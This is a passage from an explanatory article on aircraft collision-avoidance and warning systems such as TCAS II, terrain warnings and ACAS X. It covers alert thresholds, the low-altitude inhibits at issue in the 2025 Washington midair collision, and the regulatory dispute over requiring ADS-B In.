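# Certified Runtime Monitors and Advisory Systems in Safety-Critical Autonomy

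## What onboard warning and advisory systems do

An onboard warning or advisory system monitors a vehicle's surroundings, predicts whether the vehicle is heading for a hazard, and alerts the operator in time to avoid it. Some systems also take over the controls. Engineers call this general type of system a runtime monitor because it checks, during operation, whether a vehicle or one of its components is heading toward an unsafe state. Of these systems, the collision avoidance equipment on airliners has the fullest public record. It is a backup for when air traffic control and the pilots' visual lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

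Late on 27 July 2026, the crew of Delta flight 1568 was about to land in Atlanta when it broke off the approach, worried that another aircraft would not clear the runway in time. Delta 2472 had just taken off from a parallel runway. The controller told both crews to turn right and climb to 4,000 feet, which put one jet in the path of the other (Cooper, *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes*, CNN, 2026). Almost immediately, both cockpits received a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre that the crew must follow at once. The departing crew announced that it was "responding R-A" and, when the controller asked for a left turn, told him to stand by, according to the radio exchange printed in WSB-TV's *2 Delta planes nearly collide at Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta International Airport* (2026). The controller then steered the two aircraft away from each other.

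It is uncertain how close the planes came. Cooper puts them about 1,800 feet apart, with a 600-foot difference in height. AJC's *2 Delta planes have close call at Atlanta airport* (2026) gives 1,230 and 550 feet, although both sets of figures come from the same flight-tracking service. It is also unclear whether the advisories alone ended the conflict. The equipment gives only vertical guidance, so the turns came from the controller. The investigation by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, will have to establish how much the advisories and the turns each contributed to the final separation.

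### From sensing to response

Onboard warning and advisory systems all follow the same sequence. A sensor measures the position of another object, and a tracker combines successive measurements to estimate the object's speed and direction. The system then projects that motion forward, usually in a straight line, to predict how close the object will pass and how soon. If the result falls below a threshold, the system issues advice, which a person or an automated system must act on.

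Errors at one step carry into the next. A bad altitude reading produces a bad track and then a bad prediction, and the threshold comparison cannot detect the error. In most of these systems the last step depends on a person, whom the designer can train but whose response the designer can only assume. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the logic in the airliner equipment assumes the pilot starts to manoeuvre five seconds after the instruction and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g*. If the pilot responds later or more gently, the separation will be smaller than the computer predicted.

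### How TCAS II works

Large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry TCAS II, the second type of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS I, for smaller airliners, points out traffic but gives no instructions. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control on the ground, though it uses the transponder, a radio that aircraft carry to answer controllers' radar queries.

TCAS II sends its own queries on 1030 MHz, and nearby transponders reply on 1090 MHz. It calculates range from the delay before each reply and takes altitude from the other aircraft's own report. A directional antenna gives a bearing too coarse to show which way the other aircraft is heading, which is one reason TCAS II never gives instructions to turn. Modern transponders also broadcast an identity code about once a second without being queried. TCAS II uses these codes to query each aircraft individually,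 every five seconds when it is far away and every second as it gets near.

From a run of replies the computer works out how long the two aircraft have until they are closest. The quantity is called tau, and in its simplest form it is the range divided by the speed at which the range is shrinking:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{|\dot r|}$$

A 2011 FAA booklet on TCAS II credits John Morrell of Bendix, an avionics manufacturer, with the idea of basing warnings on time rather than distance. A pilot needs a certain number of seconds to react, whatever the speed of the traffic. A fixed warning distance would give too few seconds against a fast jet and more than needed against a slow one.

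Two aircraft at 8,000 feet, flying straight at each other at 240 knots each, close at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists the thresholds for that height as 40 seconds for a first alert and 25 seconds for an instruction, so the alert comes at about 5.3 nautical miles and the instruction at about 3.3. Across all heights, the first threshold ranges from 20 to 48 seconds and the second from 15 to 35. The aircraft must also be close in altitude, now or on their projected paths. Tau, the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed, is misleading when they drift together slowly, because it can be large even when they are only a few hundred feet apart. In those cases, TCAS II uses a fixed distance instead.

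The first alert is a traffic advisory. The crew hears "Traffic, Traffic", and the intruder's symbol on the display becomes a yellow circle. The advisory means only that the crew should look for the other aircraft and be ready.

If the aircraft keep converging, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, Climb". The symbol becomes a red square, and the vertical speed indicator shows the rates to avoid in red and the rate to fly in green. To choose the advisory, the computer models a standard climb and a standard descent, picks the direction that gives the greater separation, and then looks for the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. The word "advisory" is misleading here, because the FAA circular classes a traffic advisory as a caution and a resolution advisory as a warning, which calls for an immediate response.

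Two aircraft on a collision course are no safer if both climb, so their TCAS II units must coordinate to choose different directions. Usually one aircraft identifies the threat slightly before the other. Its unit checks that no message has arrived from the other aircraft, then selects a direction and transmits it, and the second unit excludes that direction from its own choice. Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address then reverses its advisory.

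As the encounter develops, TCAS II may strengthen its advice ("Increase Climb"), reverse it ("Descend, Descend NOW") or weaken it to "Level Off" once there is enough separation. When the aircraft are moving apart, the crew hears "Clear of Conflict". If the aircraft descends below the height at which TCAS II stops giving instructions, the resolution advisory disappears without this announcement, and the danger may not have passed.

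The advisories TCAS II can give depend on what the other aircraft carries. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, both crews get coordinated instructions. If it has only an ordinary altitude-reporting transponder, only the crew with TCAS II gets an instruction. If its transponder does not report altitude, TCAS II can issue a traffic advisory at most. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft with no working transponder.

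### Thirty years to a requirement

Work on an onboard collision avoidance system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Early designs were meant to work without cooperation from the other aircraft, but they provided no link for coordinating opposite manoeuvres. By the early 1970s several manufacturers had cooperative systems that performed well in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them. The systems would have produced so many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports that crews would have stopped believing them, and each protected only against aircraft carrying the same equipment.

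The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, asked the FAA in 1969 and again in 1971 to support low-cost collision avoidance systems for all civil aircraft. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counts 116 recommendations that the board made on mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1987, eleven of them specifically for an onboard system.

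The problem of equipping aircraft eased in the mid-1970s, when the Beacon Collision Avoidance System used the transponders that most aircraft already had. A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop the beacon design into TCAS. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service in 1982, with the displays hidden so that engineers could count the alerts without pilots acting on them. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, with the displays visible and the crews free to follow them.

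After a DC-9 airliner and a single-engine Piper Cherokee collided near Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, Congress passed a law requiring TCAS II. The FAA issued its rule in January 1989. It covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats and set a deadline of the end of 1991, which Congress later moved to the end of 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization required such systems worldwide from 2003, after a Saudia Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 collided in 1996.

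The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces the number of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, by more than 90%. They also found that TCAS II would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Regulators accepted that tradeoff, and any system that moves a vehicle off its planned path involves some version of it. TCAS II is still the system normally installed, although its intended successor, ACAS X, has had an agreed standard for airliners since 2018.

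### Inform, command, act

Other vehicles and other hazards have their own versions of the chain.

A terrain awareness and warning system compares an aircraft's position, height and flight path with a stored map of the ground, and uses a radio altimeter to measure the actual clearance. It gives a caution first and then, if the aircraft is still heading for the ground, the instruction "Pull Up". This instruction takes priority over a resolution advisory.

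Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on its F-16 fighters, also predicts the flight path against a terrain map. If the pilot has done nothing by the last moment when a recovery would still work, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

Automatic emergency braking in cars uses radar or a camera to measure the gap to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast it is closing. The system usually warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does not react.

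The most useful way to classify these systems is by how much each may do on its own authority. Some only inform, such as TCAS I, traffic advisories, and cockpit displays that show traffic from ADS-B, the equipment with which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. Others issue commands but leave the controls with the crew, as resolution advisories and "Pull Up" warnings do. Automatic ground-collision avoidance and emergency braking control the vehicle directly. A single product may move from one level to the next during an encounter, as TCAS II does when it follows a traffic advisory with a resolution advisory.

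Each step up, from alert to instruction to automatic action, saves time. A pilot who hears "Traffic, Traffic" has to look at the display, work out where to search, find the other aircraft and decide what to do. "Climb, Climb" removes nearly all of that work, and a system that acts on its own also removes the human delay. But each step also makes errors more serious. An unnecessary traffic advisory leads only to a glance, while an unnecessary resolution advisory takes an aircraft off its assigned altitude. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

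### Four ways an alert can turn out

A *correct alert* gives timely warning of a real hazard, but the safety margin may still be small. On 18 April 2026, two Southwest jets at Nashville came within perhaps 500 feet of each other, according to tracking data cited by Fortune (2026), although the FAA said both crews had responded to onboard alerts.

A *missed hazard* is a real danger that triggers no alert, or triggers one too late to use. A *nuisance alert* occurs when the system works as designed but the situation does not call for an alert. A *false alert* results from wrong data or a fault. People often treat nuisance and false alerts as one category, as when the NTSB writes of "false or unnecessary" advisories. However, a designer can reduce nuisance alerts by changing thresholds or logic, while a false alert caused by a faulty altimeter cannot be fixed by changing a threshold.

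An incident in Boston on 20 June 2026 involved both a false alert and a real hazard that neither cockpit's systems announced. An American Airlines Airbus began its take-off run and stopped after eight seconds because of a cockpit error message about the aircraft's own systems. The crew found that it was a false alarm and set off again 23 seconds later, towards an intersecting runway where a Delta Boeing 737 was about to land. The Delta pilots saw the Airbus and abandoned the landing, and the jets passed 670 feet apart. According to preliminary NTSB findings described in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026), neither crew received a collision warning, and the control tower alarm sounded only after the Delta crew had begun to avoid the Airbus.

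TCAS II withholds alerts under certain built-in conditions, called inhibits. One inhibit blocks resolution advisories near the ground, below 900 feet when descending and 1,100 feet when climbing. The airliner in the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, was below that floor, so the lack of a resolution advisory was probably not a malfunction. A hazard can therefore go unannounced even when every component meets its specification.

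Nuisance alerts appear to be by far the most common of the four. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) cites a figure from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, that more than 80 percent of TCAS II alerts arose when the aircraft were safely and intentionally separated. The figure is twelve years old, but the cause remains. An airliner may climb fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, where it will level off as cleared. TCAS II does not take the clearance into account, so it projects the climb onwards, predicts a collision and issues an advisory.

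The same error can cause both false alerts and missed hazards. If an aircraft's transponder receives the wrong altitude, every nearby TCAS II will use that altitude. The FAA circular warns that this can cause the system to issue an advisory when it shouldn't or fail to issue one when it should.

### What "certified" means

For these systems, "certified" means only that an authority has accepted evidence that a system meets a published standard, for a stated use. RTCA, a US standards body, published the performance requirements and test procedures for the current version of TCAS II in 2008. The FAA adopted a corresponding Technical Standard Order, which is a minimum performance standard for a piece of equipment. Installing the approved unit in a particular type of aircraft requires separate approval, and an airline needs operational approval to use it.

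A system's stated use matters as much as the standard it meets. An ADS-B traffic display may show a pilot more than a TCAS II display does, including the direction each aircraft is moving. However, FAA guidance says an ADS-B display is not for collision avoidance unless it is certified for that function. TCAS II is certified for it, but as a backup to air traffic control, right-of-way rules and the pilots' own lookout, and the FAA circular states that it cannot ensure safe separation in every case. Each authority also makes its own certification decisions. Europe did not recognise the ACAS X standard for airliners until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit it until then.

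## Deciding when to alert

The TCAS II standard sets how many seconds before closest approach the crew hears each alert. These times are a compromise, because a later alert is based on a better prediction but may leave the crew too little time to respond. Predictions are less reliable further ahead because aircraft turn, level off and slow down in ways the computer cannot predict.

### Time to closest approach

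Tau is the range divided by the closing speed. An aircraft 1 nautical mile away and closing at 200 knots will arrive in 1/200 of an hour, or 18 seconds.

That answer is exact only if the two aircraft are heading straight for each other. Suppose instead that they will pass at a distance *m*, with a relative speed *v*, and that closest approach is a time *t* away. Pythagoras gives the range, $r^2 = m^2 + v^2t^2$, and dividing the range by the rate at which it shrinks gives

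$$\tau = t + \frac{m^2}{v^2 t}$$

The second term is small when the aircraft close fast, but it can be much larger than the first when they close slowly. If two aircraft approach each other at a relative speed of 10 knots and will pass about 600 feet (0.1 nautical miles) apart, tau falls to a minimum of 72 seconds and then rises, although the aircraft are still getting nearer. The longest threshold in TCAS II is 48 seconds, so a test based on time alone would not trigger an alert.

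Slow closure can also become fast with little notice. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 90 seconds. If one of them turns and the closing speed jumps to 200 knots, tau falls to 9 seconds.

TCAS II therefore builds a distance into the calculation. Engineers call the result modified tau:

$$\tau_{mod} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,|\dot r|}$$

Here *D* is a distance threshold. Modified tau reaches zero when the range falls to *D*, so the alert comes by then, however slowly the aircraft are closing. At long range, modified tau is almost equal to plain tau.

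Both the time and the distance grow with altitude. The FAA's 2011 booklet on TCAS II lists them as follows.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s or 0.30 nm | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s or 0.33 nm | 15 s or 0.20 nm |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s or 0.48 nm | 20 s or 0.35 nm |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s or 0.75 nm | 25 s or 0.55 nm |
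| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s or 1.00 nm | 30 s or 0.80 nm |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s or 1.30 nm | 35 s or 1.10 nm |

An intruder 18 seconds away at the same height therefore produces different alerts at different altitudes. At 1,500 feet, the crew has only a traffic advisory. At 3,000 feet, it already has an instruction to climb or descend. At 30,000 feet, it would have received that instruction when the intruder was about 35 seconds away.

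TCAS II uses shorter alert thresholds near the ground because controllers space aircraft closely around airports, and a 35-second threshold there would make crews climb away from traffic that was never going to hit them. Pilots do not react faster near the ground, however, so the shorter thresholds give them the least warning at low altitude, where the aircraft also has the least height to spare.

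### Why most alerts turn out to be unneeded

When a hazard is rare, most alerts will be unneeded even if the detector is very good. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100,000 is a real hazard, that the system detects 99% of real hazards, and that it also alerts in 1 of every 10,000 harmless encounters, whether because of bad data or because the logic reads the situation as worse than it is. Ten million encounters then contain 100 real hazards, of which the system catches 99. The other 9,999,900 encounters produce about 1,000 alerts. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alerts are real, or 9%:

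$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.0001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.09$$

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alerts that are real, which stays at 9%. Cutting unneeded alerts to 1 in 100,000 raises that share to about half, but tightening the threshold to do this will usually mean missing some real hazards or catching them later.

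A low share of real alerts does not prove that the threshold is wrong. If *p* is the probability that an encounter will end badly, an alert is worth giving when

$$p \times C_{miss} > (1-p) \times C_{unneeded}$$

where the two costs are those of a missed hazard and of an unneeded alert. If a missed collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded climb, the system should alert at any probability above about 0.1%. Almost all the alerts near that threshold will be unneeded, and giving them is still the right choice. The weak point of the rule is that it treats the cost of an unneeded alert as fixed, whereas people who hear many of them may respond worse to the next one.

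Air traffic controllers' radar software sounds a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The NTSB report on the Washington collision cites an analysis of 607 such alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers at terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports, did not respond to 44% of them. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. Estimates put the share of nuisance alerts, which give the controller no useful information, at 81–87%. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever of three algorithms triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious each conflict is.

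Cockpit alerts were also common around Washington, where ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National Airport between April 2023 and March 2025. It is impossible to say how many prevented a collision. The one collision in that period happened without a resolution advisory.

### Terrain warnings: looking down, then ahead

Designers of early ground-proximity warning systems had to make the same compromise with poorer information. A radio altimeter measured the height above the ground directly beneath the aircraft, and a computer calculated how fast it was shrinking. This method caught steep descents and gradually rising ground, but it gave little warning of a mountainside ahead, because the ground directly beneath the aircraft stayed far below until the last few seconds.

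The radio altimeter also cannot distinguish a descent to a runway from a descent into a field, since both bring the ground closer at the same rate. Designers therefore set some of the warnings to relax once the crew had lowered the landing gear and flaps. This prevented alerts on ordinary landings, but it also gave less protection to a crew about to land in the wrong place.

The FAA required ground proximity warning systems on large airliners after a TWA Boeing 727 hit a ridge in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Twenty-one years later, an American Airlines Boeing 757 fitted with such a system crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died. The crew had turned the wrong way at night and was still descending among mountains. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied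 power and pulled up, but left the speed brakes extended.

Look-ahead systems, which check the flight path against a stored terrain map, reached airliners in the late 1990s. They typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and a warning about half a minute before. The database also stores runway positions, so the software can allow less clearance only near runways. In 2000 the FAA required such systems on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats.

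A terrain warning system's database can be incomplete. In April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tu-154 crashed short of the runway at Smolensk, killing all 96 people aboard, after its terrain system repeatedly warned the crew. The airport was missing from the database, so the system would have sounded even on a safe approach.

Setting an earlier threshold on the older equipment to gain the extra time would have triggered warnings over every hill. The map made earlier warnings practical by removing many of the unneeded ones. TCAS II gained similar information when transponders began to report whether an aircraft was on the ground, but its low-altitude threshold stayed the same.

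### The Washington collision as a threshold case

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. An Army Black Hawk was flying towards the jet along the Potomac River, on a charted helicopter route. The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across that route.

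About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. NTSB chairwoman Homendy told Congress in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that five airplanes were then approaching from the south in the dark. Poor radio reception had also cut out the word "circling", from which the helicopter crew would have learned that the jet was not flying straight in.

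Three warnings came in the last half minute:

- The conflict alert sounded in the control tower. About six seconds later, and some 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether it had the jet in sight.
- The jet's TCAS II issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before impact, which fits the 20-second threshold for that height.
- The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet 17 seconds before impact, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction.

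The aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level. The jet's crew saw the helicopter roughly one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised a collision was coming.

Nineteen seconds is short for an alert that only prompts the crew to look for traffic. The FAA estimates in its guidance that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise a collision course, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. That left the crew of flight 5342 about six seconds to hear "Traffic, Traffic", read the display and work out where to look, at night, against city lights, while turning to land. The airline had also trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

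Below 900 feet in a descent, the crew will get only the traffic advisory. At higher altitudes, its short notice matters less because an instruction follows about 10 to 15 seconds later if the aircraft keep converging.

### Where the 900-foot floor came from

The floor is one of several inhibits that take effect in turn as an aircraft descends. TCAS II stops giving "Increase Descent" below 1,450 feet above the ground and "Descend" below 1,100. It drops all resolution advisories below 1,000 feet and all spoken alerts below 500. Each threshold can shift by 100 feet, so the floor is 900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 for a climbing one. This gap keeps alerts from switching on and off when an aircraft flies near the threshold.

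The first two inhibits stop the system from sending a low aircraft towards the ground. The floor under all resolution advisories has a different origin. According to a footnote in the NTSB report, aircraft waiting to take off set off resolution advisories in landing aircraft under the original settings. Mode S transponders, a newer type, can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, so the software could ignore the waiting aircraft, but nobody adjusted the floor to take advantage of this. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) describes the inhibit altitudes as a tradeoff to minimise nuisance alerts.

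Like waiting aircraft, aircraft that pass close to each other on purpose can cause nuisance alerts near an airport. TCAS II often issues resolution advisories even when one crew has the other aircraft in sight and is deliberately passing close to it, a practice Washington's controllers relied on heavily. Radar data showed airplanes and helicopters there coming within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. With a lower floor, TCAS II would respond to some of those passes by telling crews to climb when they were a few hundred feet up and about to land. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether the floor could be lowered safely, and to require the change only if it could.

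Crews may also not know the height below which resolution advisories stop. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots, and only one answered correctly. The display does show "TA ONLY" in yellow when resolution advisories are inhibited.

### What different equipment would have done

The investigation produced two sets of simulations. The NTSB replayed the recorded positions through the alerting rules of an ADS-B In display. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the collision avoidance systems at least 100 times for each setup, with different errors added to the position data. Its simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed every resolution advisory after five seconds, or after three seconds if it was a follow-up. The laboratory counted near mid-air collisions because its model did not include aircraft size, and it estimates that about one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

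| Equipment simulated | Carried by | Floor for resolution advisories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Jet | Lowered to 300 ft | Risk of near mid-air collision down by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa | Jet | Unchanged | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier; no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa | Jet | Lowered to 300 ft | Risk down by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr (draft design) | Helicopter; jet keeps TCAS II | Unchanged on the jet | Risk down by more than 50% |
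| ADS-B In display with spoken alerts | Jet | Not applicable | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before impact |
| Tablet traffic app | Helicopter | Not applicable | Alert 48 seconds before impact |

The figure of more than 90% applies to ACAS Xa with a lowered floor. With today's floor, ACAS Xa would have given the crew an earlier traffic advisory but no instruction. Lowering the floor on the existing TCAS II would provide a large part of the benefit, so the inhibit seems to have been a bigger factor in this accident than the age of the logic. More broadly, FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% over TCAS II while reducing alerts by 65%.

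These percentages come from replaying one encounter with small variations and assuming that pilots always comply. They show how much a 300-foot floor would have helped on 29 January 2025, but not how many additional advisories crews would receive on ordinary approaches, so they are not enough to decide whether the floor should change.

The draft ACAS Xr design stops alerting below 200 feet, close to the helicopter's altitude, so in some runs it could not alert at all. The laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

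An ADS-B In display gives no instructions, and the simulation shows only when its alerts would have sounded. The first, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", would have come 40 seconds before the advisory the crew actually heard. That is an advantage, since Australian investigators cite field trials in which a traffic alert made a pilot's visual search eight times as effective. But the crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide to break off the landing. In airspace with 390 close passes a month, an alert with a one-minute look-ahead would presumably also have sounded on many uneventful approaches.

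The helicopter's pilots already had something similar, a traffic app on two tablets, at least one of which was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. The app could have shown an alert 48 seconds before impact. But the crew's helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and pilots who flew the route told investigators they were too busy at low altitude to look down at a screen strapped to the thigh.

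Associated Press' *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) attributes the helicopter's failure to broadcast its own position to security concerns. Army rules allowed helicopters to fly such missions without ADS-B Out, but the NTSB found that the crew had selected a transponder mode that should have broadcast the position, and that wrong settings in the unit prevented it. The board concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was still tracking the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet could still query its transponder, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast.

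### The dispute over ADS-B In

Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended making ADS-B In mandatory. The FAA has required aircraft to broadcast their positions in most controlled airspace since January 2020, but has only encouraged operators to install ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that the existing rules were good enough for safety and that it would not add to them for now.

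The agency's position has since become less clear. At the NTSB's hearing on the accident, a senior FAA air traffic official said that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In on newly built aircraft and on any aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is mandatory. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* that by September 2026 the FAA had still not told the board whether it would write such a rule. The board judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. Meanwhile, to address the hazard itself, the FAA is reviewing helicopter routes in several cities and has barred controllers around Reagan National from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other.

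Cost depends heavily on the aircraft. Boeing and Airbus offer ADS-B In on several current models. American Airlines has fitted it to more than 300 Airbus A321s and says it made arrivals more efficient in two trials with the FAA, so an airline may recover some of the expense. Older types are harder to equip. When the accident happened, no manufacturer had a certified ADS-B In product for the model of jet involved.

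The Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act, makes compliance cheaper for light aircraft. According to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), it sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 and lets most private aircraft under 12,500 pounds use alternatives such as portable receivers, with the FAA deciding which equipment qualifies. But the Black Hawk's crew had a portable receiver, and the NTSB regards such devices as a supplement to, not a substitute for, a display built into the pilot's normal instrument scan.

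The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act. The version the NTSB analysed would require aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B, which the board considered much weaker than requiring the equipment to work. Turbine-powered civil aircraft would need it in most of the airspace where ADS-B Out is required, but most other civil aircraft would need it only in the zones around busier airports. A committee would negotiate the details, and the FAA would have to adopt its recommendations. The FAA would also have to evaluate lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa, and the results would go to another committee, on which the NTSB had no seat.

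On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle between the two chambers to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) describes the measure as covering equipment to see other aircraft and to transmit a position, but only the requirement to see other aircraft is new for civil aircraft. With ADS-B In, a crew in the position of flight 5342 would get an earlier and more informative alert, but it would still get no instruction because the measure would leave the 900-foot floor in place.

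The terms for military aircraft were still unsettled, and Cruz hoped for a vote before the end of the year. Three days after the announcement, Daleo (2026) reported in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* that Senator Jerry Moran, chair of the Senate aviation subcommittee, would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027. At that point, 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open. In December, lawmakers still had not settled the military provisions, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport that month, but it postponed the flights after lawmakers and the NTSB objected and now aims to resume them in January.

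## Choosing the manoeuvre: written rules and computed tables

When a conflict requires an instruction, the system must decide whether the aircraft should go up or down, and how fast. TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over several decades. ACAS X uses a table of penalties that a computer calculated before the flight. Both systems choose from the same set of instructions, but in the same encounter they can choose different ones and issue them at different moments.

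### How TCAS II picks an advisory

TCAS II first estimates when the two aircraft could be too close horizontally. This period, called the critical interval, starts at the time given by modified tau and ends at the time given by plain tau. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), the computer then extends the intruder's current climb or descent in a straight line and compares it with a standard climb and a standard descent by its own aircraft. Both manoeuvres assume that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

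Suppose both aircraft are level, the intruder is 200 feet above, and closest approach is 25 seconds away. The modelled pilot takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the target climb or descent rate, which leaves 17 seconds at that rate. Either manoeuvre would therefore move the aircraft about 460 feet. A descent would put it 660 feet below the intruder. A climb would take it through the intruder's altitude and leave it only 260 feet above, so TCAS II chooses the descent.

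TCAS II sets a required vertical separation for each altitude band. If the aircraft can achieve it without crossing the intruder's altitude, TCAS II normally chooses the non-crossing direction, even when crossing would give more separation. Otherwise, it chooses the direction that gives the greater separation, or a descent if the two are equal.

TCAS II then looks for a milder instruction in the same direction, such as "Do Not Climb" or a limit on the rate of climb. If the required separation is 400 feet and the intruder is 200 feet above, staying level is not enough and the crew must descend. If the intruder is 500 feet above, "Do Not Climb" is enough and the crew can continue in level flight.

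To coordinate, a unit that has selected a climb sends the other unit an instruction not to climb. It repeats the instruction every second while the advisory lasts, and each time it can transmit up to 12 times within a tenth of a second to make sure it gets through. The unit with the lower address has priority in a tie, and under some conditions it may override a direction it has already received if that direction would make the aircraft cross altitudes. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) reports no known coordination failure in service.

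TCAS II repeats its projections throughout the encounter. If a mild advisory no longer gives enough separation, it strengthens the advisory, up to a full "Climb" or "Descend". If that also falls short, it tests whether reversing direction would work. If not, it may raise the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute. For all these changes it assumes a quicker response from the pilot, who reacts in 2.5 seconds and, for a reversal or an increased rate, accelerates at 0.35 *g*.

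### Why the rules became hard to change

These steps are fairly simple, but the full specification is complicated because straight-line projections are often wrong. Engineers compensated with wider margins and extra rules for noisy sensors, pilots who responded late and unusual manoeuvres. They tested the logic on simulated encounters, changed the rules by hand where the results were bad, and tested it again. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, by 2010 nobody could still explain why some of the rules were there.

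The rules also affected one another, so when engineers tried to correct a problem with the critical interval, the change had unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. The FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) describes the accumulated code as difficult to interpret, and says that engineers had to write new test cases for each change and retest the rest of the logic extensively. The current version of TCAS II, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (2013).

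A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 exposed a gap in the rules. TCAS II told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, reversing the other crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow this. Engineers later changed the logic to cover this case. The article argues that such a fix addresses one specific situation, and that general robustness requires a different design.

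### Describing the problem instead of the answer

MIT Lincoln Laboratory began work on a different design in 2008. Engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation. Engineers therefore no longer write the rules for choosing an advisory.

The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a cost for each action and outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past.

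The 2013 prototype that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe has five state variables, each divided into a limited number of values:

| State variable | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | ±4,000 ft | 31 |
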